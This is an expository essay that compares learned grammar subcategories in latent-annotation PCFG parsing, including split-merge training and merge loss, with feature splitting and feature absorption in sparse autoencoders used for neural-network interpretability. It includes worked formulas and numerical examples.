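# Learned Grammar Subcategories as a Precedent for Judging Dictionary Features in Neural Networks

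## Background: grammar subcategories and dictionary features

A parser is a program that takes a sentence and returns its grammatical structure as a tree. Between about 2005 and 2010, researchers in computational linguistics built parsers that learned to divide the usual grammatical categories, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, into finer subcategories that nobody had specified in advance. Training favoured whatever divisions made a collection of example trees more probable. Some, but not all, of the subcategories matched distinctions that linguists draw.

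Researchers who study neural networks now work with something similar to learned grammar subcategories. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a large set of units, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script. In a bigger autoencoder, several narrower units often replace a single broad one. That raises questions about how fine the division should be and how much a readable label is worth. The parser builders faced versions of both questions with material that is easier to check.

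### Treebanks and the grammars read off them

A treebank is a collection of sentences with their grammatical trees, which human annotators have drawn or corrected. The standard English treebank is the Penn Treebank. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes it as containing over 4.5 million words of American English, more than half of them with trees. A program proposed each tree, and an annotator corrected it.

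The Penn Treebank's designers kept the number of labels small because rare labels leave little data for statistics. It has 36 part-of-speech tags, plus 12 for punctuation and currency signs, while the earlier Brown Corpus had 87 simple part-of-speech tags. Subject and object pronouns share one tag, and prepositions (*of*, *in*) and subordinating conjunctions (*while*, *if*) share another, IN. The designers argued that this loses nothing, since a word's position in the tree shows which kind it is. That is true for a person looking at the whole tree, but not for the simplest grammar one can build from the treebank.

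That grammar is a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG: a set of rewrite rules, each with a probability. Here is a tree for "I need a flight", adapted from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*:

```
(S (NP (PRP I))
   (VP (V need)
       (NP (DT a) (NN flight))))
```

S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase, PRP a pronoun, V a verb, DT a determiner and NN a noun. Each node and its children form a rule, such as S → NP VP at the top, NP → PRP for the subject and NP → DT NN for the object. To get the probability of NP → DT NN, one counts the times NP expands as DT NN in the treebank and divides by the number of NPs. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all its rules.

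When a sentence is ambiguous, the parser returns the most probable tree. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "Book the dinner flight" and a small grammar with invented probabilities. The sensible reading, in which the flight serves dinner, has a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The other, in which someone books a flight on behalf of the dinner, has a probability of 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the parser returns the first.

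To score a parser, researchers compare its trees with the annotators' trees on sentences held out of training. They treat each tree as a set of labelled phrases, such as "NP from word 3 to word 4". Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that also occur in the annotators' tree, and recall is the share of the annotators' phrases that the parser found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2|*t* ∩ *g*| / (|*t*| + |*g*|), where *t* is the parser's set and *g* is the annotators'. Researchers usually train on sections 2 to 21 of the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text and test on section 23. According to the course notes *Statistical Parsing* (2017), an unmodified PCFG scores about 73% on this test, while the best parsers of the time scored above 90%.

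The main problem with the plain grammar is that a rule's probability depends only on the category on its left-hand side, so noun phrases have the same rule probabilities wherever they appear. This is badly wrong for English. Jurafsky and Martin report that 91% of subjects in the Switchboard corpus of speech are pronouns, compared with only 34% of objects. Across all positions, the pronoun rule has a probability of .25 and the determiner-plus-noun rule .28, and the plain grammar has to use those figures for both subjects and objects.

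*PCFG Models of Linguistic Tree Representations* (Johnson, 1998) calculates how large an error this can cause, using an imaginary corpus with two kinds of tree. Both contain a verb, its object and a prepositional phrase, as in "saw a man with a telescope". In one, the prepositional phrase modifies the noun, and in the other it modifies the verb. When noun attachment makes up 48% of the corpus, about its share in the real treebank, a PCFG estimated from that corpus puts the share at 15%.

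The problem comes from the rule NP → NP PP (PP is a prepositional phrase), which only the noun-attached tree uses. Noun phrases directly under the verb phrase expand this way 48% of the time, while those inside prepositional phrases never take a modifier in this corpus. The grammar averages over all noun phrases, so it gives the rule a probability of 0.19.

### Repair by hand

Johnson addressed this by adding the parent's category to each label. A noun phrase under S, typically a subject, becomes NP^S, and one under a verb phrase, typically an object, becomes NP^VP. The two then have separate rules and probabilities. In the two-tree corpus, this raises the estimated share of noun attachment from 15% to 46%, close to the true 48%. On real treebank sentences, it raised precision from 73.5% to 80.0% and recall from 69.7% to 79.2%.

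Johnson describes a node's label as a "communication channel" between the phrase below it and the rest of the tree. A richer label carries more information, but it also adds rules to the grammar. The number of rules grew from 14,962 to 22,773, all estimated from the same sentences, so each estimate rests on less evidence. Adding detail to labels past the point where this loss outweighs the gain is called oversplitting.

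The same experiments also show that a distinction can be well founded in linguistics without improving a particular statistical model. Johnson rebuilt the trees in the form that generative linguists usually assume for modifiers and expected this to help, but it made no significant difference. On reflection, Johnson found this unsurprising, because linguists devised that form within a theory that allows dependencies between distant parts of a tree, and a PCFG cannot express such dependencies.

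In *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing*, Klein and Manning (2003) took manual annotation much further. They found that a subject noun phrase in their data is 8.7 times more likely than an object to consist of a pronoun alone, and they looked for similar differences. They tested each proposed division of a category by reparsing a development set of 393 sentences, and kept the division if the score improved. Several divisions restored distinctions that the treebank's designers had removed. For example, they split the IN tag six ways to separate prepositions from conjunctions and from words like *that*. Marking verb phrases by the form of their main verb, which separates "is buying" from "to buy", was among the most valuable steps.

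Klein and Manning's final grammar reached an F1 of 86.3% on test sentences of up to 40 words. Not every sensible-looking distinction helped. The treebank has extra tags for grammatical function, such as whether a phrase gives a location or a time. Keeping them all lowered the plain grammar's development score from 72.6% to 71.5%, although the time tag on noun phrases helped when they added it back alone.

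### Latent annotation

Klein and Manning searched for subcategories by trial and error, guided by their knowledge of English. Matsuzaki, Miyao and Tsujii (2005), in *Probabilistic CFG with latent annotations*, used a learning algorithm instead. A latent annotation is an unobserved index that divides a treebank category such as NP into subcategories NP-1, NP-2 and so on, up to a fixed number. The treebank labels a node as an NP but doesn't give its index, so how the indices are used is determined during training. The numbers are arbitrary, so NP-3 and VP-3 have no more in common than NP-3 and VP-7.

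Their example is "the cat grinned", whose tree has six labelled nodes. Write x₁ to x₆ for the hidden indices. With the indices filled in, the probability of the tree is again a product of rules:

```
P(T, x) =  π(S-x₁)
         × β(S-x₁  → NP-x₂ VP-x₅)
         × β(NP-x₂ → DT-x₃ N-x₄)
         × β(DT-x₃ → the) × β(N-x₄ → cat)
         × β(VP-x₅ → V-x₆) × β(V-x₆ → grinned)

P(T)    =  Σ P(T, x)   over every choice of x₁, …, x₆
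```

Here π is the probability that the top node carries a given index, and β is the probability of a rule. Since the indices are unobserved, the probability of the tree in the treebank is the sum over all possible index assignments. With 16 indices per category, this three-word sentence has 16⁶ assignments, nearly 17 million. The algorithm avoids listing them by working up from the words and storing, for each node and index, the total probability of everything below that node.

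Training then uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm uses the current rule probabilities to compute how likely each index is at each node of each tree. Then it treats those likelihoods as fractional counts and re-estimates the rule probabilities from them. Each round raises the likelihood of the treebank or leaves it unchanged, but different starting values can lead to different solutions.

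With 16 indices for every category, Matsuzaki and colleagues reached an F1 of 86.6% on the same test sentences, level with Klein and Manning's grammar. Linguists contributed only some handwritten rules for finding the main word of a phrase. The equal scores show that the learned subcategories were about as useful for parsing as the handmade ones, though the two sets may not draw the same distinctions. In *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006) later let the number of subcategories vary between categories by repeatedly splitting all of them and undoing the least useful splits.

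Neural parsers have since replaced these grammars. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook now presents a neural method in its main chapter on parsing and covers PCFGs in an appendix.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

Single neurons are often poor units to inspect in a neural network, though they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap. This works tolerably when few properties are present at once. A feature, in this usage, is a property that the network represents.

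A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of the layer's activity. If *x* is one such sample, a list of 512 numbers, the autoencoder computes the following:

```
encoder:   fᵢ(x) = ReLU( Wₑ(x − b) + c )ᵢ
decoder:   x̂     = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ
loss:      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|
```

Each *i* is one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. The encoder computes how active the latent is on this input. *Wₑ* is a table of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the original activity by adding up the latents' directions *dᵢ*, each scaled by its latent's activity. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the latents' total activity, and the constant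 λ sets how strong the penalty is.

The penalty is essential because an autoencoder with more latents than neurons can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. The penalty steers training towards those in which few latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method at several kinds of site inside a language model.

Bricken and colleagues call the latents themselves "features". Using separate terms is safer, because the question is usually whether a latent captures a feature of the network.

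The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and found that where a small dictionary has one latent, a larger one has several narrower ones. They named this feature splitting. Their best example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

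The three latents looked redundant at first, but on inspection each responded to something different. One preferred letters within base64 strings and another preferred digits. The digit latent made sense once the researchers considered how the language model receives its text. Neighbouring digits are fused into a single chunk, so the chunk after a lone digit will not be another digit, and this helps with prediction. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary readable text. A person would probably not have written down these divisions beforehand. Still, this is only one example where close study revealed meaningful distinctions, and it is little evidence of how many splits in a large dictionary would do the same.

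Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set more coarsely. If so, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it seems to. However, they also observed that latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, which complicates the picture somewhat, because a larger dictionary does not simply divide each latent of a smaller one into more specific latents. A general latent can also fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead, a fault known as feature absorption.

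### How the two line up

The table pairs the parts of the two methods by analogy. None of these papers established the pairings.

| Role | Grammar with latent annotations | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Learned unit | Subcategory, such as NP-3 | Latent |
| Fineness | Number of subcategories | Dictionary size |
| Training objective | Likelihood of the treebank's trees | Accurate reconstruction plus sparsity |
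| Going finer | Splitting a subcategory | Feature splitting |
| Going coarser | Merging two subcategories | Removing a latent |

The last two rows fit least well. In the method of Petrov and colleagues, the program itself splits NP-1 in two, so the descendants can be traced. Researchers notice feature splitting afterwards, when they compare separately trained dictionaries and look for latents that are active on the same text. Merging pools the statistics of two subcategories into one that covers the cases of both, whereas removing a latent takes its contribution out of the sum and makes the reconstruction worse unless other latents compensate.

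Four larger differences affect what one can carry over from grammars to autoencoders.

A treebank supplies the coarse categories. Petrov and colleagues began with 98 symbols: 45 part-of-speech tags, 27 phrase types, and 26 intermediate symbols needed to give every node at most two children. A person interpreting a subcategory such as NP-3 therefore already knows that it is a kind of noun phrase. An autoencoder's latents begin as numbered units with no labels, so a person interpreting one can misread both the broad category and the finer distinction.

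Each node in a parse has exactly one subcategory, whereas an autoencoder can activate several latents at once and add their contributions. Training may leave it uncertain whether a given noun phrase is NP-1 or NP-2, but the phrase cannot be both. To mark both subject position and plural number, a grammar therefore needs a subcategory for each of the four combinations, while an autoencoder could use two latents and activate both for a plural subject. A dictionary can thus represent the same distinctions with fewer units, but its latents can also overlap, and either a general latent or a specific one may represent the same input.

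The parser chooses a tree by computing with the rules for subcategories such as NP-1 and NP-2, so it certainly uses them. Whether English has such categories is a separate question. Petrov, in *Generative and Discriminative Latent Variable Grammars*, treats the treebank's trees as a coarse trace of the true underlying processes, but this is a hope about language that a good parser does not by itself confirm. The autoencoder's latents, by contrast, describe a different model, which already worked before the autoencoder existed. Bricken and colleagues ask whether networks are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they leave the question open.

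They do offer evidence that the description reflects something real in the network. When they replaced the layer's activity with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents, the language model kept 79% of the layer's usual benefit to its predictions. When they held a single latent at a high value, the model produced text that fitted the latent's interpretation. When they trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they got latents for single words and others they could make little sense of. These tests make it hard to dismiss the latents as patterns in the training text. But they fall well short of showing that the network has the same divisions as the dictionary, and a grammar never has to pass a test of that kind.

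Researchers agree on an outside score for parsers. They test every parser on the same section of text, against trees that annotators drew without reference to anyone's subcategories. Bricken and colleagues report that they looked for some time for a comparable measure for autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory. Three years later, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes evaluation as mostly indirect, because the true features of a trained network are usually unknown. It notes that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. It also cites work in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

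F1 is only a partial advantage, however, because researchers strip the indices off before scoring, so that NP-3 and NP-7 both count as NP. The score measures whether a set of subcategories helps to find the right coarse tree, not whether the subcategories are the right ones. Petrov compared two ways of training latent-variable grammars that ended with similar F1 scores, although one divided noun phrases most finely and the other verb phrases.

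## How split-merge training decides which subcategories to keep

The algorithm of Petrov and colleagues chooses which subcategories to keep by likelihood alone, not F1. Likelihood means how probable the grammar makes the treebank's sentences and trees. The algorithm splits every category in two, retrains the grammar, estimates how much each split adds to the likelihood, and undoes the half of the splits that add least. It then repeats the cycle on the larger grammar, up to six times.

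Undoing splits limits the time and memory that training needs. With 16 indices for every category, Matsuzaki and colleagues needed 15 to 20 hours of training, and both time and memory rose faster than the number of indices. They concluded that using 32 or 64 would require a way to find smaller models that parse equally well. Some of the indices were wasted. For example, the comma has its own tag in the treebank, and splitting that tag into 16 is useless because all 16 produce the same comma.

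The comma also shows why you can't simply split the most frequent categories. Determiners and prepositions are common too, and they do have subcategories, but Petrov and colleagues saw little to gain from splitting them exhaustively before starting to model rarer categories inside verb phrases.

### Splitting and retraining

The starting grammar has 98 symbols, 236 rules with one child and 3,840 rules with two. It is the smallest grammar that keeps every category used to compute the F1 score. Richer starting labels, such as Johnson's NP^S, would have narrowed the search. Petrov and colleagues decided against them because a person would have had to guess which ones to use, and learned subcategories were supposed to make that unnecessary.

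When the algorithm splits every symbol in two, the rule S → NP VP becomes eight rules, since it contains three symbols. Four of the eight expand S-1 (S-1 → NP-1 VP-1, S-1 → NP-1 VP-2 and so on), and each starts with about a quarter of the old rule's probability. The split alone changes nothing, because NP-1 and NP-2 behave identically. Training would leave them identical, since it would assign each exactly half of every noun phrase in the treebank.

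The algorithm therefore adds 1% random noise. If this makes NP-1 slightly more likely than NP-2 to become a pronoun, NP-1 receives slightly more than half of the pronouns, and the next round of training makes it even more likely to become one.

Expectation-maximization needs two numbers for each subcategory at each node. The inside probability, IN, is the probability that the subcategory produces the words below the node. The outside probability, OUT, is the probability of everything else in the sentence together with that subcategory at that node. For the noun phrase in "the cat grinned", they are:

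```
IN(NP-x)  = Σ β(NP-x → DT-y N-z) × IN(DT-y) × IN(N-z)     over all y, z
OUT(NP-x) = Σ β(S-w → NP-x VP-v) × OUT(S-w) × IN(VP-v)    over all w, v
```

IN(DT-y) is the probability of the rule DT-y → the, and OUT(S-w) is the probability that a tree starts with S-w. Once the program has the inside probabilities, it computes the outside ones from the top down. Because the treebank already supplies the shape of the tree, the time for both steps grows in proportion to the length of the sentence, rather than with the cube of the length as it would without a tree.

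Multiplying IN by OUT gives the probability of the whole tree with that subcategory at that node. Suppose a noun phrase is the pronoun *he*, used as the subject of a sentence, and that NP-1 has an inside probability of 0.2 and an outside probability of 0.9, while NP-2 has 0.01 and 0.1. (Real outside probabilities are far smaller because they include all the other words, but only their ratio matters here.) The products are 0.18 and 0.001, so NP-1 receives 99.4% of this noun phrase and NP-2 receives 0.6%.

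The fractional count of a rule at a node is the product of the parent's outside probability, the rule's probability and the children's inside probabilities, divided by the probability of the tree.

Expectation-maximization can converge to a poor solution when the grammar is large. Growing the grammar in stages helps, because each stage starts from a smaller grammar that already works. At 16 subcategories per category, staged training scored about one point of F1 higher than training all 16 at once.

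### The merge loss

After retraining, the algorithm estimates how much likelihood the grammar would lose if each new pair became one category again. Take a single node labelled A, where A now has the subcategories A-1 and A-2. Before merging, the probability of the tree is

```
IN₁ × OUT₁ + IN₂ × OUT₂
```

If A has other subcategories as well, they contribute further terms that the merge leaves alone.

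Merging pools the statistics of A-1 and A-2. The merged category therefore produces the words below the node with a probability between the two old ones. It is their average, weighted by *p*₁ and *p*₂, which are the relative frequencies of the two subcategories in the treebank. The outside probabilities simply add up, because a parent that could produce either A-1 or A-2 can now produce A. After merging, the probability of the tree is

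```
(p₁ × IN₁ + p₂ × IN₂) × (OUT₁ + OUT₂)
```

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the factor by which merging at this node changes the probability of the tree. Multiplying these factors over every A in every tree estimates the effect of merging A-1 and A-2 everywhere. A product close to 1 means the split was nearly useless.

For the comma tag, both inside probabilities are 1, since the tag always produces a comma. The expression before merging is then OUT₁ + OUT₂, and it is the same after merging because *p*₁ and *p*₂ sum to 1. The ratio is therefore 1 at every comma in the treebank, so merging does not lower the likelihood.

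If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.5, the probability for the pronoun is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.181 before merging and 0.105 × 1.0 = 0.105 after. The ratio is about 0.58, so merging at this one noun phrase would make its tree a little over half as probable as before.

A bit of algebra shows what the two cases have in common. Write *q*₁ for OUT₁ / (OUT₁ + OUT₂), the share of the node that A-1 would get from the surroundings alone. The probability lost at the node is then

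```
(OUT₁ + OUT₂) × (q₁ − p₁) × (IN₁ − IN₂)
```

Merging two subcategories at a node loses no likelihood if both are equally likely to produce the words below it, as with the comma. It also loses none if the surroundings favour the two subcategories in proportion to their overall frequencies. A split is therefore useful only when it carries information between the inside of a phrase and its surroundings, which fits Johnson's description of a label as a communication channel.

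The loss can also be negative. If a pronoun is an object, where NP-2 is more likely, the outside probabilities in the example swap places. Merging then raises the tree's probability from 0.029 to 0.105, a factor of 3.6. The algorithm still keeps the split if such exceptions are rare enough. With nine noun phrases that each give a ratio of 0.58 and one that gives 3.6, the product is about 0.03, so merging would still greatly reduce the likelihood.

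### Why the test comes after training

The merge loss takes little computation because training has already produced the inside and outside probabilities. Petrov and colleagues reject the more obvious method of splitting each category separately, retraining, and measuring how much the likelihood rises, partly because each candidate would need its own training run.

Their other reason is that some splits may help only in combination. For example, to learn that *he* belongs in subject position, a grammar needs both a noun phrase subcategory for subjects and a pronoun subcategory that mostly produces *he*. If it splits only the pronoun tag, the tag still sits under an NP that is the same for subjects and objects. The surroundings then don't change the probability of either kind of pronoun, so *q*₁ always equals *p*₁ and the split gains nothing. Splitting only the noun phrase doesn't help with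 *he* and *him* either, because both kinds of noun phrase lead to the same pronoun tag. A method that tried the two splits one at a time would therefore miss the distinction. If the algorithm makes both splits and trains them jointly, removing either one causes a loss.

The merge loss is still an approximation, because it is calculated as if each node were the only one to change. When a category occurs twice in a tree, merging affects both places, and the effects can interact. Petrov and colleagues expect the interaction to be weak because the occurrences are often far apart. This reason is less convincing when one noun phrase is directly inside another, as in "a man with a telescope". An exact figure would require recomputing the probability of every tree for every candidate merge, which they considered too much computation.

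The algorithm also evaluates each merge with all the other splits in place, but then undoes half of the splits at once. If two splits capture the same information in different ways, each can look dispensable while the other exists, and the algorithm may remove both. The next cycle splits every category again, so training may recover the lost distinction.

### How many splits to undo

The merge loss ranks the splits, but Petrov and colleagues chose how many to undo, setting the share at 50%. In the first cycle, the 98 symbols become 196, and undoing 49 of the 98 splits leaves 147. The grammar grows by about half in each cycle instead of doubling, and after six cycles it has 1,043 subcategories instead of more than 6,000. Petrov and colleagues report that undoing these splits did not reduce accuracy.

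Likelihood on the training trees cannot determine when to stop splitting. A split grammar can always match the unsplit one by giving both halves the same probabilities, so the best achievable fit never gets worse as the number of subcategories rises. Merging uses a fixed quota instead, removing half the splits in each cycle whether nearly all of them are useful or hardly any are. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which discusses evaluating language models on text generated by grammars of this kind, therefore seems to go too far in describing the result of splitting and merging as an optimal trade-off between fine categories and generalization.

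Smoothing provides a second defence against oversplitting. A subject noun phrase really does differ from other noun phrases, but if its subcategory has seen few examples, the other noun phrases are still a useful guide. The algorithm therefore moves each rule probability slightly towards the average for the base category:

```
p′ = (1 − α) × p + α × p̄
```

Here *p* is the rule's probability for one subcategory, and *p̄* is its average over all subcategories of the same treebank category. Petrov and colleagues used α = 0.01. If a rule never occurred for NP-3 in training but its average for noun phrases is 0.3, its smoothed probability is 0.003. The parser can then use the rule when a new sentence requires it.

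The value of α made little difference. Smoothing helped large grammars but slightly hurt small ones, whose subcategories are distinct and have plenty of data. It also makes the choice between splitting and merging less absolute, because subcategories can stay separate and still share some of their evidence.

### Putting a price on size

Other researchers used a penalty for large grammars instead of a quota. Stolcke and Omohundro's *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging* (1994) worked in the opposite direction, from the most specific grammar to more general ones. Their task was also harder because their program received only sentences and had to find the tree structure as well. Cohn, Blunsom and Goldwater (2010) use the term "grammar refinement" for the easier task, which starts from a treebank.

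Stolcke and Omohundro's program begins with one rule for each example sentence, which fits the data as closely as possible and generalizes to nothing. It then tries two operations. Merging turns two categories into one, and chunking gives a sequence of categories a name of its own. The program scores each resulting grammar M on the data X by its posterior probability:

```
P(M | X)  ∝  P(M) × P(X | M)
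```

P(X | M) is the likelihood, the probability of the data X given the grammar M. P(M) is the prior, the probability of the grammar before any data, and it is lower for grammars that take more bits to write down. Each category symbol in a rule takes log N bits, where N is the number of different categories.

One of their examples has the sentences *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. The starting grammar and the one that the program should find are:

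```
start:   S → A B     S → A A B B     S → A A A B B B     A → a     B → b
goal:    S → A B     S → A S B                           A → a     B → b
```

The starting grammar gives each sentence a probability of 1/3, so the likelihood is 1/27. In the other grammar, the three sentences use each S rule three times in all, so each has a probability of 1/2. The sentences then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the likelihood is 1/64. The general grammar fits worse, by about 1.2 bits. But it contains 9 category symbols instead of 17, and at log₂ 3 bits each this saves about 12.7 bits. The general grammar wins easily. (This leaves out the cost of the words and a further prior on the rule probabilities.)

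If each sentence instead occurs 100 times and no others occur, the saving is still 12.7 bits, but the loss of fit is about 125 bits, so the specific grammar scores better. Stolcke and Omohundro regard this as a strength of the method, because hundreds of examples should have included some longer strings if the language allowed them. The example also shows that the number of categories worth having depends on the amount of data, even when the proportions in the data stay the same.

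Stolcke and Omohundro faced the same problem that Petrov and colleagues later described, which is that some changes to a grammar help only in combination. A chunking step usually improves the score only after further steps, so a program that always takes the best immediate step gets stuck. To avoid this, Stolcke and Omohundro kept between 3 and 10 promising grammars at once. Their program recovered a series of small test grammars, but preliminary trials on real text gave mixed results, which they attributed mainly to sparse data.

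The prior may have had less influence on the choice of categories than its place in the formula suggests. In a related report, *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction*, Stolcke and Omohundro applied the method to models that treat a sequence as a chain of hidden states. Changing the prior had little effect on the course of the search, except possibly on when it stopped. The likelihood and the search procedure largely determined which states to merge. Stolcke and Omohundro add that a more informative prior should change this.

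A Dirichlet process takes a different approach and places a prior on how many categories there are. One can picture it as breaking a stick of length 1. The first category gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on without end:

```
πₖ = vₖ × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₖ₋₁)
```

Here *vₖ* is the fraction broken off at step *k*, and *πₖ* is the resulting share of category *k*. A setting α controls the fractions, which average 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the first category gets half of the stick on average and the second a quarter. The number of categories is unlimited, but most have tiny shares, and only some of them will appear in a given body of data.

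Liang, Petrov and colleagues (2007), in *The Infinite PCFG Using Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, applied this idea to context-free grammars. Finkel, Grenager and Manning (2007), in *The Infinite Tree*, applied it to dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on. In the simplest model of Finkel and colleagues, the probability that a word below parent category *j* has category *k* is

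```
(nⱼₖ + α × βₖ) / (nⱼ + α)
```

where *nⱼ* is the number of words already below *j*, *nⱼₖ* is the number of those in category *k*, and *βₖ* is the category's share of a stick common to all parents. Suppose there are 100 words below *j*, 60 of them in category *k*, with *βₖ* = 0.2 and α = 10, the value in their experiments. The next word has a probability of 62/110, or 56%, of joining category *k*. If 0.05 of the common stick is still unused, a brand-new category has a probability of 0.5/110, or less than half a percent. The word and its dependents would have to fit the new category about 124 times better to make it the likelier choice.

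This lets the data determine the number of categories only in part, because the modeller still has to choose a prior that strongly affects it. When Finkel and colleagues gave the simplest model no tags to start from, it learned between 943 and 2,437 word classes from the same treebank, depending on the one setting of the prior that controls how evenly a class is expected to spread its probability over the vocabulary.

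Petrov describes a third kind of penalty, for grammars trained to find the right tree for a given sentence. It is an L1 penalty on the weights of the grammar's rules, the same form that Bricken and colleagues applied to the activity of latents, and it drives many weights to zero. In one version, some rules can then refer to a fine subcategory while others refer to the whole category, so the noun phrase can be complex in one part of the grammar and simple in another.

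### Prediction and meaning

All of these criteria favor subcategories that improve predictions, and the penalties only set how large the improvement has to be. Which predictions count depends on the training objective. Split-merge training raises the joint probability of trees and words, so it can keep a subcategory that helps predict which nouns occur, even if that subcategory never helps to choose between two trees. Petrov suggests that this is why split-merge grammars are most detailed in noun phrases, while grammars trained only to find the tree are most detailed in verb phrases. Nouns are generally harder to predict than verbs, whereas the complexity of verb phrases is more syntactic.

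None of the formulas includes a term for meaning. A grammarian may distinguish the comma in a list from the pair of commas around an aside, but the merge loss for that distinction is exactly zero. Petrov and colleagues' grammar does separate capitalized determiners such as *The* from lower-case ones such as *the*. Capitalization helps predict whether a phrase begins a sentence, though few people would call it a grammatical category.

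A penalty for size doesn't reliably remove meaningless divisions. Massung and Kundu (2013), in *Probabilistic Grammars and Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, describe a test by Liang's group with 1,000 sentences from an invented grammar of 15 rules. Ordinary training left 150 active rules, while training with the Dirichlet process left 25. Although the adjectives *big* and *black* are interchangeable in the invented grammar, the smaller learned grammar had three adjective categories, one of which produced only *big*. Someone who didn't know the true grammar could easily mistake that category for a real class of size adjectives.

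A preference for small grammars can even favour the wrong analysis, as Stolcke and Omohundro found with subject-verb agreement. A context-free grammar has to duplicate many rules to keep singular and plural apart, so the preference can lead to trees that group the words wrongly.

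## What the sparse autoencoder's objective rewards, and rules proposed for merging

A sparse autoencoder's training objective has no term for meaning either. It adds a penalty on latent activity to the reconstruction error, and that penalty is enough to produce feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers.

### How sparsity produces absorption

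Suppose a language model represents two properties of a word by two perpendicular directions of length 1: *w*₁ for "starts with S" and *w*₂ for "is the word *short*". Since *short* starts with S, *w*₂ never occurs without *w*₁. Leaving everything else out, the model's activity takes one of three values:

| Word | Activity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start with S | 0 | 0.7 |
| Starts with S but is not *short* | *w*₁ | 0.2 |
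| *short* | *w*₁ + *w*₂ | 0.1 |

The obvious dictionary has an S latent with direction *w*₁ and a *short* latent with direction *w*₂. It reconstructs all three values exactly. Both latents are active on *short*, so the average number of active latents is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

If the *short* latent instead points along *w*₁ + *w*₂, which at length 1 is the direction (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2, it can rebuild *short* by itself, so the S latent can stay inactive on that word. Reconstruction is still exact, but the average number of active latents falls to 0.3.

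The L1 penalty charges for total activity instead of the number of active latents, and it favours the same change:

```
                   activity on w₁     activity on w₁ + w₂     average L1
separate latents   S = 1              S = 1, short = 1        0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2  = 0.4
absorbed           S = 1              short = √2              0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.341
```

The encoder can compute this. If the S latent's encoder weights are *w*₁ − *w*₂, its activation is 1 on other S words and 0 on *short*. No other exact dictionary can have lower total activity, because when all directions have length 1, the latents' total activity is at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and the absorbed dictionary reaches that minimum on every word.

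Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the fault and proved that it can develop gradually. They add a share δ of *w*₁ to the *short* latent's direction, so that the S latent's activity on *short* falls to 1 − δ. Reconstruction stays exact for every δ from 0 to 1. In the example, the L1 cost is

```
0.2 + 0.1 × (2 − δ)                   if the new direction may grow longer than 1
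0.2 + 0.1 × ((1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²))     if it is scaled back to length 1
```

Both expressions fall all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so training can reach full absorption by small steps, each of which lowers the loss. (Without the rescaling, the L1 cost ends at 0.3.)

Other ways of enforcing sparsity don't remove the incentive. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, point out that absorption frees one of those *k* places, which the autoencoder can use to reconstruct something else.

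Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on four invented features. The autoencoders recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength. Its latent then stayed weakly active when both features occurred, at 0.22 instead of 1, and acted as a small correction. Absorption was also partial when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

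They also found the *short* case in a real language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it was inactive on *short*, and a latent for that specific word was active instead. The *short* latent contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off had little effect. The language model therefore did use the information that *short* starts with S, even though the dictionary's S latent missed it.

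### Splitting without finer structure

Absorption happens only when one property always comes with another, but splitting can happen without this. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) consider two yes-or-no properties, A and B, in *Interpretability as Compression*. Two latents can represent every combination by addition. A third latent for "A and B" adds no information, yet it always lowers the average number of active latents, from *p*(A) + *p*(B) to *p*(A) + *p*(B) − *p*(A and B).

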